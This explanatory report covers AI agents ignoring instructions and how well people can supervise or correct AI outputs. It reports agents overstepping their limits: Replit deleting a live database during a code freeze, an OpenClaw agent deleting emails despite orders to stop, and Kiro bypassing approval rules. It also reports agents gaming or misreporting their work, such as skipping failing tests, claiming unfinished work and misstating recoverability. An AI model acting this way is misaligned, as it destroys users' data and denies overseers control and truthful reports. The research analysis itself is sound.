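Many of the people in those studies overlooked an agent's mistakes. Jason Lemkin and Summer Yue, however, had given the right instruction before anything went wrong. Each had told an agent not to act, but it acted anyway. The condition that failed was the last of the four for closing a reasoning gap, that the agent uses what the person has told it.

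### A database deleted during a code freeze

Lemkin founded SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for people starting software companies. In July 2025 he was building an app with Replit, a service whose coding agent writes and runs programs from plain-English requests. The app was a front end for a database of business contacts, according to the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

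Lemkin had some warning. Tom's Hardware quotes his earlier complaints about "rogue changes, lies, code overwrites, and making up fake data", although he still seemed positive about the agent at the end of the eighth day. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to a report from The Register in AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). He had also declared a code freeze, an order to leave the program as it is.

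On 18 July, the ninth day, Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted his live database during the code freeze. The database contained records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*. In another post that day, he complained that Replit was "constantly ignoring code freezes", so the agent had already ignored the instruction before it deleted the database.

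Most of this account comes from Lemkin's own posts and screenshots. In *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, Nolan (2025) wrote only that the agent had "reportedly" deleted the database. But Replit's chief executive apologised, so the company doesn't seem to dispute it.

The agent called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and claimed to have "panicked" (SFist, 2025). This explanation is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model can write a plausible explanation from whatever text it has, including the question. Lemkin asked, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) quotes one of the agent's statements, "I deleted the entire database without permission during an active code and action freeze". This nearly repeats the question,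 so it doesn't show that the agent still had the freeze in its context when it ran the commands.

The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't recover the data, and he seems to have believed it. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a way to restore an app and its database to an earlier checkpoint. Replit later recovered the data. Lemkin was right about the freeze, but he relied too much on the agent's account of the damage.

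The freeze was an instruction in words, and the agent was still able to delete the live database. The reason it did so is not known. The scaffold may have dropped the instruction from a conversation that had run for days, or the agent may have had the instruction and not followed it.

### An inbox and an instruction to wait

In February 2026, Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using OpenClaw, the scaffold that also ran the research agents left alone for six days. She gave it her real inbox after it had done well enough on a small "toy" inbox to earn her trust, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*.

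Willison (2026) reproduces posts by Meta's safety director about her OpenClaw agent and describes her screenshot. She had asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. It began running commands to move old messages to the trash, including everything from before 15 February that wasn't on a list to keep. At 6:00 pm she asked what was going on. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she told it to stop again, in capitals. The agent carried on. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to her Mac mini and killed the processes there.

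Wang, Zhu and colleagues say that the agent irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. "Irreversibly" is doubtful because the commands in the screenshot refer to the trash, from which people can usually recover messages for a while.

Yue called it a "rookie mistake", according to 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her*. She blamed compaction, in which a scaffold replaces a long record with a summary that fits in the model's context. She wrote that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that the summary omitted her original instruction.

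This explanation is plausible, but her posts don't include the summary, so nobody else can check it. It would also explain why the trial on the toy inbox went well, because an inbox that small might never have triggered compaction. If so, repeating the trial would not have revealed the fault.

Compaction doesn't as easily explain why the agent kept going despite three orders to stop, since she sent them after the deletions had begun. The scaffold may have held her messages until the agent finished a series of commands, but this is a guess.

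### What compaction removes

In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues based an experiment on Yue's case. They asked an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest deletions from an inbox but not to act until told. When the record passed 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), they compacted it and sent a message such as "continue", which didn't authorise any deletions.

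In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. The compaction summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those (8 percent) and in 28 of the 75 where the instruction was missing (37 percent). When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13.

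Losing the instruction therefore made a violation much more likely, but it wasn't the only cause. In 13 sessions, the agent deleted emails even though the user had told it not to in their latest message. The comparison with the period before compaction also doesn't isolate the effect of losing the instruction, because the agent had not yet received the message to continue, which might have prompted some deletions by itself. The experiment shows that Yue's explanation is possible but doesn't confirm it.

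Summaries lost such instructions in other settings too. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues put one instruction into long records of chats, tool use and online research, the summaries kept it only 17 percent of the time on average. Labelling the instruction as important helped, but not nearly enough. In one set of tool-use records, it raised the share that the best open summariser kept from 24 to 38 percent. Summaries of shorter records kept far more, up to about 90 percent of instructions at 10,000 tokens.

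Losses in real coding sessions seem to be smaller. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 269 constraints that users had given in 44 sessions and found that the next summary dropped 19 percent of them. The difference is probably due in part to the fact that Wang, Zhang and colleagues often attached their instruction to records on unrelated subjects, while the users' constraints concerned the work in progress.

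The loss was very uneven.

| What the user had specified | Share missing from the next summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

Prohibitions such as Lemkin's and Yue's are especially vulnerable to compaction because obeying them leaves no trace in the agent's files. If the summary drops a prohibition, the agent can't reconstruct it from those files, as it usually can with a request for a feature.

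Losses also increase with repeated summaries. In another test, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. The first summary omitted about one rule on average, and the tenth omitted about two, although the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

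A benchmark that scores only the finished work might not reveal any of this. Compacting earlier and more often made little difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Salle and colleagues also found that when agents cheated, they started before the first compaction. So those agents broke rules that were still in their context, much as the research agents exceeded a page limit they had read.

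### The wider record of incidents

Dramatic cases can distort the picture of what usually goes wrong. Wang, Zhu and colleagues sorted 695 incidents into 12 kinds of failure. They started with 3,754 records from two public collections of publicly reported harms and controversies, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. To find those involving agents, they searched for the names of 98 products, the tag "agentic", and "agent" or "bot" in titles. After removing duplicates, they read the source reports for 950 candidates and excluded 255.

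The researchers define an agent broadly, including companion chatbots, smart speakers and a car's driver-assistance system as well as agents like Replit's. They class 453 of the 695 incidents as low autonomy, meaning that a person took part in each of the system's contributions. In the other 242, the system took the lead. The table gives the five kinds of failure closest to the two cases, and one incident can count under several.

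| Kind of failure | All incidents (of 695) | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it had further effects | 152 (22%) | 114 | 38 |
| The user couldn't easily pause, redirect or limit the system | 81 (12%) | 45 | 36 |
| The failure was visible, but too late to stop the action | 60 (9%) | 6 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop the system or hand over to a person failed | 42 (6%) | 25 | 17 |
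| Those affected couldn't undo or repair the harm | 42 (6%) | 22 | 20 |

Wang, Zhu and colleagues use Replit's deletion as an example of the second kind and Yue's inbox as an example of the fourth. Failed attempts to stop a system are a small part of the record, and unnoticed errors appear more than three times as often as these attempts.

In the 114 low-autonomy incidents with an unnoticed error, the error was "most often" in a finished output that looked correct. One example is a report by Deloitte for the Australian government, which cost A$440,000 and contained invented references. In the 25 low-autonomy incidents where an intervention failed, the system most often persisted after the user objected. The researchers' examples are chatbots, such as the companion app Replika, which continued making sexual advances after users rejected them. The researchers don't say exactly how many incidents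 fit either pattern.

In 54 of the 60 cases where people saw the failure too late, the system was acting with high autonomy. One agent deleted the production database and backups of a company called PocketOS in about nine seconds, too fast for any supervisor to react, however attentive or knowledgeable.

### Finishing the task in the wrong way

Many broken instructions don't lead to incidents because the agent still completes the task. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied "delegation failures", in which an agent departs from the user's expectations about how to do the work. One user asked for advice on a document, and the agent began rewriting it. Another asked an agent to make failing tests pass, and it marked them to be skipped, which a check for failing tests would have counted as a success.

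The researchers collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, most of them about coding or running language models, from January 2025 to June 2026. A language model found 4,367 posts that described a delegation failure. Some posts described several failures, for a total of 6,623. In 13.0 percent of these failures, the agent had ignored an explicit instruction, and in 11.5 percent it had departed from the expected course, such as a plan the user had approved. The largest category, at 15.4 percent, was agents that kept running without making progress.

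Mittal and colleagues left out cases where the agent couldn't do the task. With better common sense, the agent might still have avoided some of the failures, since most people asked for advice on a document would know not to rewrite it. But when a user had given an explicit instruction, the agent didn't need more contextual knowledge from them.

In a survey for the same study, 73 experienced users each read descriptions of five of the 23 kinds of failure. The kinds they judged most serious tended to be those they thought hardest to notice, such as an agent getting around a security control or reporting work it hadn't done. These are opinions about written scenarios, but they fit the finding that people supervising web agents missed about half of the wrong results.

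### Why incidents can't give a failure rate

Calculating a failure rate requires a count of all the occasions on which the failure could have happened. Suppose one agent causes ten reported incidents in a million sessions, and another causes five in ten thousand. The first appears twice as often in an incident database, even though the second fails 50 times as often. Nobody reports the sessions in which an agent respects a freeze or stops when its user says so, so incident reports can't show how often agents fail or how often a person's correction works.

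Incident collections also miss many failures. When Wang, Zhu and colleagues checked a random sample of 280 records that their searches had passed over, they found 23 that belonged in the study. If that proportion holds for all 2,775 such records, the searches missed about 230 incidents, or roughly a quarter of the relevant incidents in the two databases. The databases don't include failures that never became public, and errors nobody noticed are especially unlikely to be reported.

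The Reddit figures have the same weakness. A delegation failure is described in 2.7 percent of the posts, but that share doesn't measure how often agents fail. The model that sorted the posts also missed about a third of the failures that human readers identified. The ranking of failures is unreliable too. Cases in which an agent gave in to the user against the evidence made up only 1.4 percent of the failures on Reddit, but 15 of the 17 survey participants who rated this failure had experienced it. Across all 23 kinds of failure, how often a kind appeared on Reddit had practically no correlation with how many participants had experienced it.

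### Remedies that don't depend on better judgement

Lemkin and Yue judged well enough what the agent should do, but their instructions had too little effect. When Mittal and colleagues asked users what they would change after a failure, the most common answer was the instructions, which accounted for 36 percent of longer-term remedies. Changing the instructions helps if the old ones were unclear, but a clearer instruction can still be left out of a summary.

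Software can restate standing instructions automatically. Wang, Zhang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages, keep a separate list of constraints, and add the list to every summary. The list preserved over 90 percent of the constraints. In a test where guessing would be right half the time, the share of choices that obeyed the constraint rose from about 54 percent to between 93 and 96 percent. The method needs only a small model and works even if the user has forgotten the instruction, but it can't help when an agent has the instruction and disobeys it.

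Permissions, which are limits set in software, can hold where an instruction does not. Wang, Zhu and colleagues argue that a prohibition typed into a conversation is just one more piece of text for the agent to weigh. Replit could have implemented the freeze by withdrawing the agent's access to the live database until Lemkin restored it. Yue's agent could have had permission to read emails but not to move or delete them. With a stop button that cut off the agent's access instead of sending it another message, she would not have had to run to her computer.

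Somebody still has to set permissions correctly, but they can do it in advance, without watching the agent. PocketOS lost its database because an access token issued for managing web domains also allowed the agent to delete production data. At Amazon, changes to production systems normally needed two people's approval, but a coding agent called Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed the rule. It then deleted and recreated a software environment, which took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

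Making actions reversible limits the damage when permissions are too broad. Replit could restore Lemkin's data, and an agent that can only move emails to the trash gives the user time to recover them. But the protection has to cover every action the agent can take. Google's Antigravity agent erased a user's entire drive partition with a command that bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

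Some actions can't be undone because they affect other people. An agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list to test what it could do. When asked to reverse this, it said it couldn't restore the member's place. The booking system could have prevented the removal by blocking one member's agent from changing another member's booking. A backup of the user's own files would not have helped.

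## People who consult or check a model's answers

Controlled experiments can show how often a person's correction works, which incident reports can't. But most of them give people answers from a model instead of an agent to supervise. Nothing happens until the person decides, so people never have to undo something the model did, and the results are only indirect evidence about agents. However, the experiments do compare a person working with a model against each working alone, which few studies of agents have done.

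### Medical advice from chatbots

Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine having a medical problem at home. In one of the ten scenarios, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right action for each. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

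The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the models the full text of the scenarios directly.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
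|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot chose the right action about as often as the control group but were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which puts its success rate at no more than about 48 percent. Although the chatbots had the medical knowledge, people using them did no better at these tasks than people using a search engine.

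The scoring probably exaggerates the gap in naming conditions. An answer counted as right if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that gave a longer list had more chances to match. The choice of action doesn't have this problem, and the models alone averaged 56.3 percent on it. The gap on that measure was smallest for Llama 3 and was not statistically significant for that model.

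### Facts and advice lost in conversation

When the models had the full text of a scenario, they mentioned a relevant condition in more than 90 percent of cases. This fell to 66 to 73 percent when a participant had to pass on the facts in conversation, and much of the information never reached the models.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's opening message gave only part of the information the model needed, and in seven of those the user mentioned more symptoms later. One person with symptoms of gallstones didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The participants had read these details, so they had the contextual knowledge, but they lacked the medical knowledge to tell which details mattered. Doctors make up for this by asking questions.

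Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model advised one of them to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second person had said that the headache came on suddenly, a classic sign of bleeding around the brain. Bean and colleagues present the different advice as an inconsistency in the model, but this detail may explain it. The first answer was still poor, because the other symptoms were alarming enough that the model should have asked more.

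An even larger loss came after the model had given useful advice. A relevant condition came up in about two thirds of conversations, but participants included one in only about a third of their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0 percent of these suggestions were right. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 38.7 percent were right, so participants were only slightly better than chance at picking the right suggestions.

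Some of the mistakes came from the models. In two of the 30 conversations, a model started with a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the user supplied more details. Another recommended both a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number. Users sometimes corrected a model. When Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms of a kidney stone, the user redirected the conversation and reached the correct conclusion.

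### Simulated patients

Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of cases and chose the right action in 57.3 percent, better than people on both tasks. Their results were unnaturally uniform. For 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did. Simulated patients and people also differed in which scenarios they most often named a relevant condition for.

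Real colleagues may leave out as much as these participants did, which is a reason to doubt benchmarks with a simulated helper, such as HiL-Bench. But the difference between real and simulated helpers isn't always so large. In the planning tasks that Tang and colleagues studied, agents ended up doing about equally well with human and simulated operators, although those operators had an automatic check and the participants in the medical trial had nothing like it.

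### What newer chatbots might change

The trial took place between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. The models already named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases when given the full text, so more medical knowledge would not help much with that task. To help users more, a newer chatbot would have to get more information out of them and explain its advice better. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether higher scores on medical benchmarks would lead to better results with real users. In their data, models scored above 80 percent on exam questions about some conditions, while people using them scored below 20 percent on the matching scenarios.

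The participants were also paid £2.25 to play a role. Someone with a real pain in their side knows where it hurts without having to remember a written description, and has a stronger reason to read the reply carefully. But they may also be too frightened to describe the pain clearly. The trial can't show which effect is larger.

### Raters who judged the same questions as a model

Participants in the medical trial came to the model for help, whereas a supervisor has to notice when the model is wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 416 people recruited online and 3,957 questions, most of them related to checking AI systems. Raters had to decide, for example, whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, or whether an agent had behaved suspiciously. Three people answered each question,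 and their most common answer counted as the committee's.

Without help, the committees were right 62.5 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 65.3 percent, but often on different questions. The bottom row of the table can be calculated from the other figures.

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Committee right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| Committee wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Someone who always knew whether to believe the human committee or Sonnet would have been right 78.0 percent of the time. The committees corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini 3 Flash did on seven of the eight question sets, even though Gemini was slightly more accurate overall.

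Common sense seems to account for some of this. When a household robot's task named specific objects and actions, people refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people accepted. But people were also too cautious. They refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused one that people accepted.

### Two ways of showing a model's work

Other raters answered the same questions with a model's help, in one of two forms.

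When raters were given candidate answers, they saw up to three from Sonnet, each with a short reason, and chose one. Shi and colleagues shuffled the answers and hid Sonnet's confidence in each to discourage raters from simply accepting its top answer.

With subtasks, Gemini split each question into smaller ones. It filled in the answers it was confident about, which raters could change, and left the rest for them. It then either split the unresolved parts further or put together a final answer for the rater to review. The aim was for people to work only on the parts where Gemini's confidence was low. But on questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96 percent of the subtasks, so raters mostly reviewed its work.

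The table compares each form of help with unassisted committees, using the model that provided it. The figures for Gemini alone and for questions the model got right are calculated from the paper's other results.

| | Candidate answers (Sonnet) | Subtasks (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 65.3% | 63.4% |
| Unassisted committee | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Assisted committee | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Where the model was wrong: unassisted | 36.7% | 36.2% |
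| Where the model was wrong: assisted | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Where the model was right: unassisted | 76% | 78% |
| Where the model was right: assisted | 84% | 89% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but assisted committees corrected far fewer of the model's errors. They did better where the model was already right. Whether assistance raises accuracy therefore depends on p, the share of questions the model gets right. Candidate answers added 7.3 points on those questions and took away 16.1 points on the others, so the change in accuracy is:

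7.3p − 16.1(1 − p)

This is zero at the break-even point, where p is 16.1/23.4, or about 69 percent. For subtasks, the gain was 11.5 points and the loss 14.4, so the break-even point is 14.4/25.9, or about 56 percent. Accuracy fell slightly with Sonnet, whose 65.3 percent was below its break-even point, and rose with Gemini, whose 63.4 percent was above its own.

The break-even point shows when assisted people do better than unassisted people, but not whether they do better than the model alone. Suppose Sonnet were right 90 percent of the time and the rates in the table stayed the same. Unassisted committees would be right about 72 percent of the time, and committees with candidate answers about 77 percent. The candidate answers would help, but the committees would still be less accurate than Sonnet alone.

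The losses also matter more than the gains to anyone who already has Sonnet's answers. With candidate answers, committees lost about 220 corrections of Sonnet's errors and gained about 190 right answers, but those 190 were on questions that Sonnet had already answered correctly.

Committees with subtasks did better than either Gemini or unassisted people, by 1.6 points on the questions held back for testing. This is a small amount of complementarity, and Sonnet alone did about as well on the same questions.

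### How the help misled people

The list of candidate answers was meant to help raters notice a better alternative to Sonnet's top answer. On questions about deception, when the top answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11 percent of the time. Picking at random from the list, which had at most three candidates, would have been right at least a third of the time. Sonnet's reasons may have persuaded the raters, or the wrong answers to these questions may also look better to people.

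One example favours the first explanation. A trading agent bought shares after tips from an insider, and told its manager that it had considered the tips but not acted directly on them. The answer key classed the report as not deceptive because it disclosed the tips, and all three unassisted raters got this right. All three raters with candidate answers called the report deceptive, as Sonnet did. They were less confident than the unassisted raters, but their doubt did not stop them from accepting the wrong answer.

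Subtasks could mislead people even when the model's final answer was correct. One question asked for a Danish film director whose birth year fit two clues. Gemini answered correctly, but the raters saw only its subtasks. Each of the three raters relied on a different fact that Gemini had filled in, and each named a different wrong director.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons are observational. They ran each condition as a separate study and have no record of assigning people to conditions at random. Only 11 people answered the household robot questions without help, so a few careful people could have changed the result. Each form of help also used a different model, so the results can't show whether subtasks help more than candidate answers or whether Gemini helps more than Sonnet.

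"Where the model was wrong" refers to answers the models gave separately, not to the help that raters saw. On two sets of questions, the models could search the web when answering alone but not when helping. One of these sets tested facts that people can look up, and on it candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points. Raters may have trusted a model that couldn't search instead of searching themselves.

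The loss of corrections doesn't depend on that set alone. When the researchers scored raters individually and weighted all eight sets equally, accuracy on the model's errors was still 11 to 13 points lower with help. They also fixed a fault in their software, which had discarded a quarter of the unassisted answers about cultures because of how people had typed them. This fault had created most of the apparent advantage of subtasks on those questions.

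### Why independent errors matter

A person can correct a model only on questions that the person gets right and the model gets wrong. The number of such questions depends on how accurate each of them is and on how much their errors overlap:

P(person right, model wrong) = P(person right) × P(model wrong) − C

Here C is the share of questions that the person and the model both get wrong, beyond what chance would produce. If their errors were independent, C would be zero, and the person would be as accurate on the questions the model gets wrong as on the rest. If the person copied every answer, they would correct none of the model's errors.

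If the errors of unassisted committees and Sonnet had been independent, useful corrections would have occurred on 0.625 × 0.347, or 21.7 percent, of questions. The actual share was 12.7 percent, so C, the difference, was 9.0 percentage points. When committees saw candidate answers, C rose to about 14 points and useful corrections fell to about 7 percent of questions.

People's errors overlapped with Sonnet's even before people saw any help. Some questions are hard for everybody and a few answer keys are doubtful, so the overlap doesn't show that people and Sonnet reason alike. They may also share sources. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a scientist and an AI may rely on the same literature, datasets and conventional assumptions, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

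When a model errs because it lacks contextual knowledge, the person checking its answer should be much less likely to make the same error. An agent that doesn't know Michael Kearns leaves his office unlocked will make mistakes that Kearns himself won't. Common sense is less reliable as a check, because people learn some of it from the same kinds of text as models do, and they disagree about a good deal of it.

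Adding reviewers doesn't restore independence if they all see the same advice. Wrong answers that three people reach separately are unlikely to outvote a right one often, but in the trading example a single explanation misled the whole committee.

### The earlier experiments

Researchers had found a similar pattern before language models were common in such experiments. The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, published in Nature Human Behaviour that October (MIT Sloan, 2024), started with 5,126 papers from January 2020 to June 2023 and kept the 74 that had measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and both together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two, but results varied widely with the task and with whether the person or the AI was better at it. The effects in the table are again given as Hedges' g, and a positive number means that the combination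 did better than either alone.

| Kind of comparison | Average effect |
|---|---|
| The person was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI was better than the person | −0.54 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 |

The gain for people who were better than the AI is consistent with what correction and harm rates would predict. As models improve, people will outperform them less often, except on tasks that depend on knowledge the model doesn't have.

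An agent writing a report or a program is closer to creating content than to choosing among options, so the +0.19 is the more relevant result. However, it comes from only 34 effect sizes and does not differ significantly from zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that in such tasks people can supply the idea or the special knowledge while the AI does the routine parts. Only three experiments had divided the work this way in advance, and their small average gain was also not significant.

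Showing people an explanation of the AI's answer, or how confident the AI was, made no significant difference. Similarly, the raters who read Sonnet's reasons still missed its errors.

The results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular system. Newer systems might also do better. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the review found no overall effect among studies from 2022 and 2023, which could mean that the shortfall was disappearing. The newer review of generative AI makes that less likely, since Vaccaro and colleagues give the shortfall there a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.18 to 0.52.

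*Confirmation bias* describes a 2021 experiment that used three difficult tasks to test whether people are most useful on cases unlike those the AI was trained on. People and AI together did not do better than the AI alone.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) replies directly to the review by reanalysing the same 74 papers. It found that most of the experiments never told participants whether their answers were right. People can't learn when to trust an AI if they don't find out when it was wrong. Experiments that gave this feedback had somewhat better results, though the paper describes the difference as tentative, and those experiments may have differed in other ways. Programmers checking a coding agent also repaired more hidden defects after seeing their results. Outside an experiment, a supervisor who misses an error may never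 find out.

### Keeping a person's judgement independent

The most promising remedy that has been tested is to show people the model's evidence but not its conclusion. Shi and colleagues report that in an earlier study by Jain and colleagues, people checking facts relied on a model more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence without its verdict. That study covered only fact-checking. The remedy also depends on the quality of the evidence, since a model that has searched for the wrong thing will show people the wrong pages.

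Shi and colleagues also propose asking people for their own answer before showing them the model's, but they didn't test this. The idea comes from research on cognitive forcing, which means designing software so that people must think before they can accept advice. In the clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues collected, doctors answered first, and the radiologists and endoscopists corrected a much larger share of the AI's errors than the assisted raters did. But the doctors were experts working on different questions, and no group saw the AI's diagnosis first, so answering first may not explain the difference.

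Recording a person's answer first certainly preserves their independent judgement if they later change their mind, but somebody then has to decide which answer to use. Shi and colleagues tried many automatic rules, such as taking the answer from the more consistent source. With unassisted committees and Sonnet, that rule raised accuracy on the test questions from 67.0 to 67.9 percent, while a perfect choice between the two would have reached 79.1 percent. Across 260 combinations of questions and methods, even the best rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

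These rules fail partly because models are often consistent when they are wrong. Sonnet gave the wrong answer all five times on each of 39 unsafe household tasks that people correctly refused. A system that consults a person only when the model seems unsure would never have asked about these tasks. Consulting people on every question would catch these errors, but it would introduce human mistakes and take much more of people's time.

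Answering first is also harder with an agent than with a quiz. A person can decide whether a household task is dangerous without seeing a model's answer, but it is impractical to write a whole program or plan a whole trip to check an agent's version. They could instead write down a few requirements for the result, such as a price limit or an expected total. But they may not know all their requirements in advance. People supervising web agents often didn't know which brand they wanted until they saw the agent choose another one.
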